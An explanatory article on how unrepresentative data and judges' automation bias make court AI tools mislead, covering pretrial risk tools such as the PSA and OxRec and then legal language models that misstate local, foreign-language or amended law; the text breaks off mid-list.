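# Unrepresentative data and automation bias in court AI tools

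## Court AI tools and the two ways they can mislead

Courts use AI tools to score defendants' risk, check filings, research law, draft text, and transcribe or translate speech. Some of these tools are points tables that fit on one sheet of paper, while others run on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Two things can go wrong with any of them, usually one after the other. The tool makes errors when its data does not match the people and cases before the court, and a judge who relies on it too readily lets those errors into the decision.

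### A bail decision in San Francisco

On 4 July 2017 San Francisco police arrested Lamonte Mims, who was 19 and already on felony probation, for gun possession. Before his hearing, a nonprofit working for the sheriff filled in a Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for him. The PSA is a risk assessment tool, which scores how likely a person is to miss court, be rearrested or reoffend. Its makers at the philanthropy Arnold Ventures started with 1.5 million case records from nearly 300 American jurisdictions. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the initiative that supports courts using the tool, they could use only about half, because the other cases involved people who had been detained or had incomplete data. From the usable records they picked nine factors, including age, pending charges, earlier convictions and missed court dates.

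The ninth factor is whether the person has been sentenced to incarceration before. Mims had served three months for violating probation on a burglary conviction, but the answer on his form was "no", ABC7 News reported. In the scoring tables of Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a "yes" adds two raw points to the score for new arrests. The tables convert raw points to a scale from 1 to 6, and two extra points raise a person by exactly one step unless the person is already at the top.

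Under a local policy document, the scores led to one of four recommendations: release with no active supervision, release with minimum supervision, release with "assertive case management", or no release. Mims's form led to assertive case management. On 11 July Judge Sharon Reardon followed that recommendation and released him, according to KPBS's *Did A Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute To This San Francisco Man's Murder?* (2017). Five days later someone shot and killed Edward French, a 71-year-old photographer, on Twin Peaks. Prosecutors charged Mims and a companion with the murder, and both pleaded not guilty. In NBC Bay Area's *Victim's Sister Blames Judge for Releasing Suspect*, a spokesman for the district attorney confirmed the miscalculation. French's sister told ABC7 News that the head of the nonprofit had written to the judges that a correct form would not have led to a recommendation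 of release.

The case establishes that a wrong score reached Reardon and that her ruling agreed with it, but not that she deferred to the score. Nobody outside the courtroom knows what weight she gave it, and the court declined to comment. She should also have had Mims's criminal record in front of her, which would have shown the jail term. Eric Siddall, a Los Angeles prosecutor, did see the case as a judge deferring to a machine. He told the reporter for KPBS that judges find it hard to go against such a score "because it's couched in science", but his county did not use the PSA.

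Someone got one man's record wrong, which is different from the data being unrepresentative in the sense that matters for most of what follows. An error caused by unsuitable data would also have passed from the form to the score, the recommendation and the ruling, but every answer on the form would have been correct, so checking the record again would have found nothing.

Even clerical errors get little checking. The same nonprofit completed 8,134 PSAs in 2025, and sheriff's staff reviewed 22 of them. San Francisco Superior Court dismissed that sample as far too small in its *Response to San Francisco Pretrials’ (SF Pretrial) Outcome Data* (2026), though the court was then ending its relationship with the nonprofit and was not a neutral critic. The staff rated the 22 forms 98% accurate, against a goal of 85%. That figure cannot be the share of forms without errors, because one flawed form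 would lower it to 95%, so it probably counts individual answers. If so, a form like Mims's, with one wrong answer in nine, would score 89%, which is above the goal.

### What goes in, what comes out and who reads it

The PSA is typical of risk assessment tools in being much simpler than the word "AI" suggests. Most of those in use rest on old statistical methods rather than machine learning, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, found in their review of the research. The PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard way of estimating how much each factor shifts the odds of an outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers so that staff can add them up. COMPAS, the other well-known American tool, takes in answers to a survey and puts out risk scores, which judges read at bail hearings and increasingly at sentencing. Its owner, the company Equivant,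 publishes little about how it works, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum. The one exception Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify is a system at Pennsylvania's parole board that combines many decision trees. (Whether the law counts a weighted sum as AI is a separate matter.)

All of these tools take a short list of facts about a person and produce a number or a category. The judge, and often the prosecutor and defence lawyer, read the result but cannot tell from it alone whether it is wrong.

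Document checkers scan a brief or draft ruling and list problems, such as citations that match no known case, for a judge or law clerk to read. One federal judge surveyed in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) used such a program to verify citations, and another said staff might occasionally run a tool to spot AI-written briefs. The dangerous output is an empty list, because it gives the judge or clerk a reason to stop looking for problems.

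A generative assistant takes in a question or a set of documents and produces fluent text, such as an answer, a summary or a draft. The judge may read this text directly, but often a clerk reads it and writes a memo for the judge, who may not know that a tool was involved. One judge in the same survey described a clerk who, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write a memo on a question she had just researched herself. Ten of the 11 cases in the AI memo did not exist. Assistants from legal publishers can look cases up in a real database, which reduces the risk of invented cases. Jaitley and colleagues point out that it is harder to prevent a tool from misstating what a real case decided, and US judges have already withdrawn orders over both kinds of error.

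Transcription and translation tools turn speech or foreign-language text into a written record. Judges, lawyers and later an appeal court may read it, and most of them will be unable to compare it with the original. Few judges in the survey mentioned such tools. One used a speech-and-text program weekly, and one said staff used AI for tasks including translation.

### Bias in the tool and bias towards the tool

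"AI bias" can mean a fault in the software or a fault in the person using it. In *AI bias*, Poama and Fosch-Villaronga (2025) call the first bias *in* AI and the second bias *towards* AI, and most of this subject falls under one or the other.

Bias in AI can enter through the data, through a programmer's choice of factors and weights, or through patterns a system learns on its own. Data can reflect past prejudice, as when arrest records depend on whom the police chose to stop. Data can also leave people out. Face recognition systems make more errors on darker skin, likely in part because their training images contained too few darker faces.

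That last example concerns representativeness, which is how closely the data used to build or test a tool matches the people, cases and conditions for which a court will use it. Those people or cases are the court's target population. Representativeness depends on the target population, so a large, carefully assembled dataset can still be unrepresentative of a particular county. Poama and Fosch-Villaronga treat moving a tool to a new setting as a risk that deserves separate attention, because it does not fit neatly into either design or use. Courts ordinarily face this risk, since few of them build their own tools.

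Bias towards AI lies in the user. Its best-known form is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output without checking it enough against other evidence. Over-reliance occurs when this tendency leads someone to follow a wrong output in a case they would have decided correctly alone. In court, this is a legal problem as well as a factual one, because a judge who defers too much gives up discretion that the law assigns to the judge. The opposite fault, algorithmic aversion, is rejecting outputs that are better than one's own judgement. However, a judge with good evidence that a tool performs badly is right to disregard it.

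### Measuring errors in 100 people

Several measures of a tool's errors sound alike and behave very differently when the population changes. Suppose a court releases 100 people and a tool flags some of them as high risk. (Real studies mostly count new arrests, which are an imperfect stand-in for new offences.)

| | Reoffend | Do not reoffend | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged as high risk | 21 | 14 | 35 |
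| Not flagged | 9 | 56 | 65 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the group in which the predicted event occurs, here 30%. The false positive rate is the share of people who would not reoffend but whom the tool flags, here 14 out of 70, or 20%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who do reoffend, here 21 out of 35, or 60%. This last measure is closer to a judge's position, because a judge knows whether a person was flagged but not whether that person will reoffend.

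Where to set the line for "high risk" is a policy choice. A lower line catches more of the nine people the tool missed but also wrongly flags more of the 70.

A tool is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If the tool in the table gives everyone it flags a 60% probability of reoffending, it is well calibrated for that group, because 60% of them reoffend. AUC (area under the curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1. The tool in the table has an AUC of 0.75.

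If the tool is then used in a court where only 10 people in 100 reoffend, and it distinguishes the two groups equally well, it will still flag 7 of the 10 who reoffend (70%) and 18 of the 90 who do not (20%). Its false positive rate and AUC are unchanged. But only 7 of the 25 flags are now correct, so the positive predictive value has fallen from 60% to 28%, while the tool still reports 60%. Its overall accuracy is 79%, compared with 90% for a tool that never flags anyone.

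Validation studies usually report AUC, and very few report calibration, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note. One systematic review they cite found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools. In *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco*, Skog and Lacoe tested the PSA on the city's own cases from 2016 to 2019 and found AUCs of 0.62 to 0.66 for its three predictions, which they rate as fair to good. But the same score corresponded to a different level of risk in San Francisco than in the national data. Among people with a score of 3 for new arrests, 77% stayed free of arrest in the national data, compared with 45% in San Francisco. Differences in how the studies counted arrests may explain part of that gap, but a judge who interpreted a 3 using the national figure would have been badly misinformed, and could not have detected the problem from the AUC.

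### How many judges use AI

Jaitley and colleagues provide the best figures for American federal judges. In December 2025 they emailed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 judges, and 112 replied. Just over 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, while 38.4% never had, and 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research, at 30%. Only two judges (1.8%) used AI to draft documents filed in cases. Two also reported using it to make decisions, and 4.5% used it to inform decisions.

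These numbers probably understate how much AI output federal judges see. Fifteen judges ticked an AI tool they used but said in another answer that they did not use AI in their work, and three of them had ticked "weekly". Judges reported more use by their staff than by themselves, and some did not know what their staff did. The response rate was 22.3%, and judges' interest in the subject or discomfort with it may have affected who answered. The questionnaire listed chatbots and legal research products, so a judge who reads a risk score every morning but uses neither would count as a non-user.

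That sample did not include state judges, who hear most American criminal cases. *Judicial use of generative AI*, from the National Center for State Courts and its partners, draws on interviews with both state and federal judges, but only 13 of them, which is enough to describe their habits but not to estimate how common those habits are.

Brazil appears to be further along. *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos* (Camargo, 2026) reported in July that AI is present in 94% of the judiciary, against 59% of public bodies, though this counts institutions, not individual judges. In December, *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026) reported National Council of Justice data showing that judges' use of AI had shot up and that only 5.5% of them systematically disclosed it. In *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*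 (Galf, 2026), São Paulo judge Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho said he moved to a civil court only because he was ready to use AI on its enormous, repetitive caseload, and insisted that his team always checks everything. He no doubt means it, but such a large caseload makes thorough checking hard.

The official position in England and Wales is more cautious. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (October 2026) commits the courts to AI that supports judicial decisions without replacing them.

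### Why the two risks belong together

Leaving the decision with a judge protects people only if the judge departs from the tool in the right cases. The table makes this easy to see. The tool there makes 23 errors in 100: 14 wrong flags and 9 misses. A judge who always follows it ends up with the same 23. Suppose another judge overrides it, meaning decides against its recommendation, in 30% of cases picked at random. That judge corrects about 7 of the errors and spoils about 23 of the 77 correct outputs, finishing with 39. A third judge overrides only 15 times, but 12 of those fall on wrong outputs, and finishes with 14. (All this treats a correct prediction as a correct decision, which is too simple, since judges weigh other things as well.)

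So a count of overrides is not very informative by itself. Skog and Lacoe found that San Francisco judges went against the recommendation in roughly three cases out of ten, which would fit either the second judge or the third, if the third overrode the tool more often. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. That finding is ambiguous too, because a small effect is desirable where the tool is wrong but means that good advice is wasted where it is right.

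Tests of the tool alone are just as incomplete, because they count errors that a judge might have caught. How closely a judge should check the tool's flags depends on how well the tool fits the court. A judge who accepted every flag would be right 60% of the time in the first court above, but wrong on 18 of 25 flags in the second.

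## How unrepresentative data produces wrong risk scores

A mismatch between a risk assessment tool and a court often arises because the tool's data came from somewhere else. It can also arise because the data is old, includes too few people from some group, leaves out everyone whom judges detained, or counts arrests in place of offences, which nobody can count.

### Data from another place

The Dutch probation service has used a tool called OxRec since 2018 to advise courts and prosecutors about suspects and convicted people. It ran the tool about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. Researchers at the University of Oxford built OxRec in 2016 from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms", 2026), the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security examined how well the tool suited its Dutch users.

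A probation officer enters 13 facts about a person, each of which raises or lowers a score. A formula then converts the total into a percentage chance of reoffending. Drug misuse, for instance, adds 0.4117 to the score for violent reoffending. That number comes from a Cox regression, a method for estimating how quickly an event happens to different kinds of people. It means Swedish prisoners who misused drugs reoffended violently at about 1.5 times the rate of otherwise similar prisoners who did not. There is no particular reason to expect the same ratio among Dutch suspects, some of whom have never been to prison.

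Before the probation service adopted the tool, its developers tried it on the records of 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. The tool greatly overestimated their risk. Drug use and violent offences were more common in the Dutch group than among the Swedish prisoners, but fewer of the Dutch group reoffended.

The lower base rate alone could have made the tool overestimate risk, as in the earlier example of two courts. Suppose 40% of the people in a tool's development data reoffend, and the tool flags 60% of the reoffenders and 30% of the others. A court where only 20% of people reoffend then starts using it.

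| Per 1,000 people | Development data | New court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffend | 400 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 240 | 120 |
| Others flagged (30%) | 180 | 240 |
| Total flagged | 420 | 360 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 57% | 33% |

The tool flags reoffenders twice as often as other people, so a flag doubles the odds that a person will reoffend. In the development data, it raises the odds from 2:3 to 4:3, or a 57% chance. In the new court, it raises them from 1:4 to 2:4, or a 33% chance. A flagged person there is less likely to reoffend than the average person in the development data, whose chance was 40%. Where the base rate is higher than in the development data, the tool underestimates risk, as may have happened with the PSA in San Francisco.

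The usual fix is to recalibrate the tool. OxRec's developers multiplied every prediction by a constant so that the average prediction matched the share of Dutch people who had reoffended. In the example above, a similar correction would mean reporting 33% instead of 57% for a flagged person. This would fully fix the problem in the example, which assumes that the tool still distinguishes reoffenders from others as well as before. But OxRec distinguished them less well in the Netherlands, where its AUC was 0.68, than in Sweden, where it was 0.75. Lowering every prediction by the same factor can't correct this because it doesn't change how people are ranked.

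The developers thought the poorer ranking might be due to differences between the two groups and between the definitions behind the questions. For 11 of the 13 facts, the Dutch definition differs from the Swedish one. Swedish prisoners counted as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch probation officers also count volunteering and caring for children. The officers are therefore applying the Swedish weight to an answer based on a different definition.

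The original tool also included migration background, which the Dutch version dropped to avoid discrimination. Dropping a factor properly requires estimating all the other weights again. Instead, the Dutch formula gives everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. It also treats everyone as having no severe mental illness, because the Dutch records had no data on it, so it underestimates the risk of people with psychosis.

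The investigation's best-known figure is the inspectorate's calculation that faults in how the probation service applied OxRec put about 21% of cases in the wrong risk category for general reoffending, usually one that was too low. Programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners and entered a wrong weight for drug problems, and the calculation also covers the two missing factors. The inspectorate compared the faulty tool with a correct version that used the same Swedish weights, so the 21% does not include any harm from those weights. The simulation counted all 2.9 million possible combinations of answers as cases, with rare combinations counting as much as common ones. The press release, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), presents this result as approximately a quarter of the service's recommendations, which the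 simulation cannot support. The inspectorate did not study how judges weighed the resulting advice. The service announced that it would stop using OxRec for the time being.

### Data from an earlier period

By the 2025 inspection, OxRec's Swedish data was 16 to 24 years old. Some delay is unavoidable, because researchers have to wait two years to find out whether people reoffend within two years. Carlson (2019), in *Using Artificial Intelligence and Big Data to Develop Tools Used in Courts*, points out that a longer prediction period makes the problem worse.

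The base rate can change over time, just as it can when a tool is moved to another country. If a county starts texting people before their court dates and fewer of them miss court, a tool built on older records will overestimate that risk for everyone. What a factor indicates can also change. Once police stop arresting people for cannabis, a clean record no longer distinguishes people who use it from those who do not. Carlson notes that a tool trained on past cases can never predict an outcome that those cases do not contain. If a court has just introduced electronic monitoring, a tool that suggests release conditions would not suggest it.

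A tool built on old data can still be useful. The Dutch probation service also uses Static-99R, a points table for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. It was built on mostly North American data from 1957 to 2007, so it ought to do worse than OxRec. But when researchers tested it on Dutch sex offenders in 2014, they found an AUC of 0.74, almost the same as OxRec's in Sweden. Perhaps the facts it uses, such as age and earlier convictions, are related to sexual reoffending in much the same way in the Netherlands and North America. That result may no longer hold, though, because the test used records from 1995 to 2002. Two companion tools, Stable-2007 and Acute-2007, have no known Dutch validation, yet the service used Stable-2007 about 1,100 times a year and Acute-2007 about 400 times.

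### Too few members of a group

A dataset can come from the right place and period and still contain too few people of some kind, so estimates for that group can be noisy. If it holds 50 women with a certain score and 10 of them reoffend, the observed rate is 20%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. With 5,000 women reoffending at the same rate, the range would shrink to about 19% to 21%. Rare events cause the same problem. Carlson gives the example of an American plan to predict which visa applicants would commit terrorist acts, where a tool with so few examples to learn from might flag many innocent people or never flag anyone.

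A small group also has little influence on an average. According to *On Behalf of Women Offenders* (2012), researchers built the early tools for sorting offenders under supervision largely on samples of men, and tested them on women much later. (Canada's Supreme Court dealt with a similar lack of testing for Indigenous prisoners in *Ewert v. Canada*.)

Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* summarises a 2016 study in which Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp compared risk scores for men and women. They used the records of 14,310 federal offenders and the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), a tool that leaves gender out. The PCRA predicted new arrests strongly for both sexes, but across all scores, men were about one and a half times as likely as women with the same score to have a new arrest, and more than twice as likely to have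 one for a violent crime. In the "moderate" range, men had a 52% chance of reoffending and women 37%.

If a tenth of the people in the moderate range are women, the combined rate is 50.5%, which is nearly right for the men but 13.5 percentage points too high for the women. If half are women, the combined rate falls to 44.5%, which is 7.5 points too high for the women and 7.5 too low for the men. Adding women to the data therefore spreads the error more evenly but does not remove it, as long as everyone with the same score gets the same prediction.

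Skeem and her colleagues suggest interpreting the scores separately for men and women. Critics object that considering gender discriminates against men, who would face harsher treatment than women with the same record. The use of gender was one of the issues in *State v. Loomis*. The researchers reply that ignoring gender discriminates against women, and that lighter sanctions for women can be fair if men's sanctions remain proportionate to their offences and prior convictions. The disagreement is partly moral, so better data will not resolve it.

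Federal probation officers use the PCRA to decide how closely to supervise people and which services to offer them, so the study does not show that any woman received a longer sentence. It also covers only one tool, though there is some sign that the problem is wider. *Comparing meters to yards*, which uses data on 241,596 young people in ten American states, describes girls and women as frequently placed in too high a risk category. But omitting a characteristic does not always have this effect. In an earlier study of more than 34,000 offenders, Skeem and Lowenkamp found that a given PCRA score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for Black and White people.

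### Selective labels

Researchers need data on what people did after release to build a pretrial tool. No such data exists for people whom the judge detained. This is called the selective labels problem, and it is why the makers of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) had to set aside many of their case records.

Leaving detained defendants out of the data skews the risk scores because judges don't detain people at random. Judges can see things that a tool's form leaves out, such as the expressions of remorse and gang tattoos that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention. In a hypothetical group of 100 defendants, everyone gets identical answers on the form. The judge detains 40 of them because of something worrying in the police report and releases the other 60, of whom 12 reoffend. A tool built on the released group will put the risk for such defendants at 20%. If half of the detained group would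 have reoffended, the true figure for all 100 is 32%.

A larger dataset from the same judges would have the same gap. A validation study would have it too, because it would also compare the tool's predictions only with the outcomes of released people. No one can tell from these records how large the error is. If the judge had reacted to something irrelevant, such as the defendant's manner or the judge's own tiredness, the detained group might also have reoffended at 20%, and the tool would be right.

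One workaround is to assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score. Stevenson and Doleac made this assumption in their 2024 simulation of a sentencing tool's effects in Virginia. The assumption ignores the information that may have led judges to detain some of those people.

Kleinberg and colleagues found a better way in 2018, using bail cases that courts had randomly assigned to judges who differed in leniency. Random assignment makes the judges' caseloads alike on average, even in traits that no form records. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, of whom 10 miss court or commit a crime, while a lenient judge releases 90 of 100, of whom 18 do. If the lenient judge would also have released everyone the strict judge did, the 20 additional people account for the 8 additional failures. The failure rate is therefore 40% for the kind of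 defendant whom only the lenient judge would release.

The same comparison can test an algorithm. The algorithm picks 20 people to detain from the 90 the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are on record. If those 20 include more than 8 of the 18 who failed, it has done better than the strict judge at the same detention rate. In the real data, the stricter judges detained additional defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk rather than concentrating on the riskiest. Judges in general released people with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48% risk. The researchers' simulations suggested that their algorithm could cut crime, which here mostly meant missing court, by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or cut detention by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

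These gains were simulated for an algorithm the researchers built, and they do not apply to the PSA or COMPAS. Even the most lenient judges detain some defendants, and random assignment cannot show what those defendants would have done if released. For them, Kleinberg and colleagues tested a range of assumptions. The method also needs more judges and cases than a small county has.

### Arrests and convictions in place of offences

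Even for released people, researchers rarely know who reoffended, only who was arrested or convicted again. The police never learn of many crimes, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the gap between recorded and actual crime varies by place and over time, partly depending on police resources.

Suppose that 30 out of every 100 people released to each of two neighbourhoods reoffend. Police patrol the first more heavily and arrest half of its reoffenders, but only a third of those in the second. For every 100 people released, the records contain 15 new arrests in the first neighbourhood and 10 in the second. A tool trained on these records that uses neighbourhood, or anything closely related to it, will rate people from the first as one and a half times as risky, though both groups reoffend at the same rate. OxRec uses a neighbourhood score and income, and the Dutch inspectorate warned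 that both could lead to discrimination against people with a migration background.

Convictions are not clearly a better measure than arrests. They leave out some people arrested by mistake, but they miss more real offences and depend on the choices of prosecutors as well as police. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies of missed court dates and broken parole conditions, which they consider easier to record accurately and less dependent on policing. This seems right for court dates, which the court records, but a parole officer who makes more checks will find more violations.

 

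The same caution applies to the finding that PCRA scores mean the same for Black and White people, because it is based on equal rates of rearrest at a given score. If police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a White person who commits the same offence, Black people rearrested at the same rate as White people would be offending less often, and the score would overstate their risk.

### How a tool can change its own data

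A court's use of a tool can affect the records that developers use to build the next version. Carlson warns of a feedback loop when developers keep updating a tool with such data. He presents this as a risk to plan for and does not measure it.

If judges detain more of the people a tool flags, fewer of those people have outcomes on record, so the next dataset contains less evidence about whether the flags were right. Policing can also distort the data. Suppose police respond to the high scores in the first neighbourhood with more patrols, and now arrest two thirds of its reoffenders instead of half. Police will then record 20 new arrests there, against 10 in the second neighbourhood. An updated tool will rate people from the first as twice as risky, up from one and a half times, even though reoffending has not changed in either neighbourhood.

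The effect can also go in the opposite direction. If closer supervision and good services help flagged people, fewer of them will reoffend. The next version of the tool may then give too little weight to the facts that identified them as needing help.

Even if a formula is never retrained, one score can affect a later one. A sentencing score that contributes to a jail term also adds points to the person's next PSA, which counts previous sentences of incarceration. A formula that never changes also becomes outdated. The Dutch inspectorate recommends retraining OxRec periodically, and notes that the probation service could have used the data it has collected since 2018. That data is Dutch and recent, but it comes from years in which the service was giving courts advice based partly on faulty scores. If that advice influenced who went to prison, the new data will reflect it.

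### What representative data cannot fix

Suppose that a court avoids all the mismatches of place, time and group. It builds a tool from its own complete and recent records, which cover everyone in the two neighbourhoods. The tool predicts 15 arrests per 100 people in the first and 10 in the second, and next year's arrests match. It is perfectly calibrated to arrests, and still wrong about offending, because a perfectly representative sample of biased records reproduces the bias. Representativeness is necessary, at least in the respects that affect the prediction, but it does not make a tool accurate or fair. (Even with flawless records, different measures of fairness can conflict when groups have different base rates.)

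Records that contain only judges' decisions are even more limited. Carlson describes a tool that suggests parenting arrangements based on past family cases. A full set of past orders would show which arrangements judges preferred, but not which were good for the children.

However, a model that copies judges can sometimes improve on their decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict what judges would decide, and found that following it would have reduced crime more than the judges' actual decisions did. This is probably because such a model keeps what judges have in common and drops their inconsistency from one case to the next. It would also keep any prejudice they share.

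Prejudice against a group in past decisions can make a tool's risk scores for that group too low as well as too high. Rambachan and Roth (2020) study how discrimination and selective labels interact in training data. If judges are harsher on one group and release only its safest members, those released will reoffend less often than other people with similar records, and a tool trained on them may underestimate the group's risk. Biased arrests would push the same group's scores up. A developer who knows only that the records are biased therefore cannot tell whether the scores are too high or too low.

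## Data gaps in legal language models, transcription and translation

A researcher can check a risk assessment tool by comparing the people in its data with those who appear before a particular court. This is harder for a generative assistant because the companies that make the best-known language models do not disclose all the text they used for training. There is also more to compare, since the text needs to match the law in force where the court sits, the kinds of dispute the court hears, and the language in which people bring them.

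A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* explains that it does best on patterns that were frequent in its training text. Suppose the training text contains 500 pages about a 30-day deadline for appeals in one country and five pages about a 14-day deadline in another. A judge in the second country who asks about the deadline may get the answer "30 days", written as fluently as a correct answer. Recalibration, the usual fix for risk scores, can't help here, because the model can be right about one rule of law and wrong about another, and there is no single number to adjust.

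### Cases that leave no published judgment

Many disputes never produce a public ruling, because the parties settle or a lower court decides the case and nobody publishes the result. Suppose 100 people bring similar claims for a workplace injury. Ninety settle for €10,000 each, and ten with unusually strong cases go to trial and win €40,000 each. The average payment is €13,000, but a model trained only on the judgments will estimate the usual figure at €40,000. If a judge asks an assistant built on that model whether a settlement of €12,000 is reasonable, it may answer that the sum is far too low.

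This resembles the selective labels problem, except that the parties and publishers do the selecting instead of judges. *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* adds that some parties and types of case barely appear in the record, and that uneven anonymisation can remove the facts that explain a result while leaving in a postcode or an employer. The article describes these mechanisms but does not measure them, which would be difficult because a researcher would need the missing settlements and unreported rulings. Tests that swap the parties' names can detect some prejudices a model has picked up, but not missing cases.

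### Small jurisdictions and languages

There is more evidence on how accuracy differs between places. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) gave three models from late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) 100 everyday legal problems taken from Reddit posts. They changed only the location, and asked each model to identify and summarise a law that applied. Two qualified lawyers compared the summaries with the real laws and found errors in 45% of the responses for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Some errors were minor, such as a wrong subsection, but the rates of serious errors varied more between the cities, at 24%, 37% and 46% respectively.

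Only 0.5% of the responses cited a law that does not exist, so a clerk who checked only that the statute was real would have missed nearly all the errors. The judge would then have received an inaccurate account of what the statute says.

The most likely explanation is that the internet contains more text about the law of California, with 39 million people, than about that of New South Wales, with 8 million. The Sydney results fit this explanation. The models made errors in 39% of their citations to Australia's national employment statute, which is lower than their overall error rate for Los Angeles, but in all 32 of their citations to the New South Wales tenancy statute. Housing questions were the hardest in all three cities, so the topic may explain part of that difference. Californian law is also concentrated in a few large codes, which may make it easier to cite correctly. Curran and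 colleagues did not try to establish the cause, and newer models may well make fewer errors in all three cities.

Language adds a further difficulty. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues tested three models on that year's entrance examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a much smaller model trained mainly on Polish text. Candidates answer 50 multiple-choice questions and then draft a judgment from a set of facts. The official examiners marked the drafts out of 100, with 50 needed to pass, and gave 37 points to GPT-4.1, 30 to Claude and 8 to Bielik.

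All three scored zero for their use of legal provisions, even though they could search a database of rulings and commentary. They cited articles that do not exist or applied real ones to the wrong point. GPT-4.1 also invented a legal problem that was not in the case. Its draft looked so professional that the examiners were at first inclined to believe it.

This result is a warning to any Polish court that used those models in 2025, but it is weak evidence about the language gap because there was no equivalent exam in English for comparison. Bielik had the most Polish training and did worst, so its small size presumably mattered more than the language of its data. Karp and colleagues describe earlier research in Brazil in which models passed the multiple-choice stage of the bar exam but did badly at drafting, so the weakness may lie in legal reasoning generally. Their study includes no model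 newer than these three, and much stronger ones have since come out.

### Amended and repealed law

When a legislature changes a statute, a language model's training text still contains the old version and years of judgments that applied it. The model may therefore cite the right section but give its old content. A judge's clerk who checks that the section exists will notice the error only by reading the current wording.

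John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, looked for this problem in Indian contract law. In 2018 India's parliament largely removed judges' discretion over specific performance, an order to carry out a contract instead of paying damages. In early 2026 the researchers gave 60 invented disputes to ChatGPT (GPT-5.2), Perplexity (Sonar) and Meta AI, and asked each assistant for a verdict, a statute and a confidence score from 1 to 10. They used Meta AI through WhatsApp and could not determine its version.

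| | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Meta AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, all 60 cases | 53 | 46 | 41 |
| Correct, 10 cases on the 2018 changes | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 | 4 (6.7%) | 9 (15.0%) | 19 (31.7%) |

The percentages in the bottom row cover all 60 cases, 50 of which concern long-established contract principles, so they do not measure errors about amended law alone. Meta AI was highly confident in all 19 of its errors, but 14 of them had nothing to do with the 2018 changes. Each assistant scored lowest on the ten cases about those changes, but only by one case compared with the preceding category, on damages and contract terms, and that difference could easily be chance.

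The confidence scores matter more for a judge, because they gave little warning of errors. In one case, a buyer had hired someone else to complete a contract without first giving the seller the 30 days' written notice that the amended act requires. Perplexity made up a seven-day period instead, although it searches the web before answering. The prompt may have encouraged overconfidence by telling the assistants to act as a senior jurist and give a definitive verdict. John and colleagues suspect that the mass of older judgments outweighs the amendment in the models' training, but they could not test this without access to the training data. They report no results for models released later in 2026.

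*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that the applicable version of a law generally depends on when the relevant events happened, so a court hearing a case today may have to apply a rule that has since changed. An assistant can therefore err by applying either an outdated rule or one that is too new, and training it on newer text would fix only the first error.

Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested both directions on German statutes. They used another model to generate questions whose answers depend on which version of a statute applies, and legal experts accepted 312 of 697. For questions about recent amendments, they chose models whose training ended before the law changed. The table shows the share of answers with the right outcome, excluding a harder set of questions that involve several provisions.

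| | No sources | Web search | Dated database of law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New law: GPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| New law: Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 87% |
| Old law: GPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Old law: Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79% |
| Old law: DeepSeek v3.2 | 37% | 40% | 50% |

Many of the questions have only two possible outcomes, such as lawful or unlawful, so 40% is no better than guessing. Without sources, neither model gave fully correct reasoning for a single question about new law. GPT-5.1 never declined to answer, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 of 115 times. Web search helped less reliably than the database. On questions about old law, it worked much better for events after October 2014 than for earlier ones, probably because search engines favour recent pages.

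### Looking the law up in a database

The last column of the table shows the effect of retrieval, which means finding relevant documents and giving them to the model along with the question. JudgeGPT, an assistant for judges in Pakistan, also relies on it. One of the German questions concerns a police officer who ordered a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver on 3 March 2017, although a judge was available to authorise it. Police gained the power to order such samples themselves that August. With a dated database, the process goes as follows:

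1. Developers store every version of each section of the law, with the dates when it was in force.
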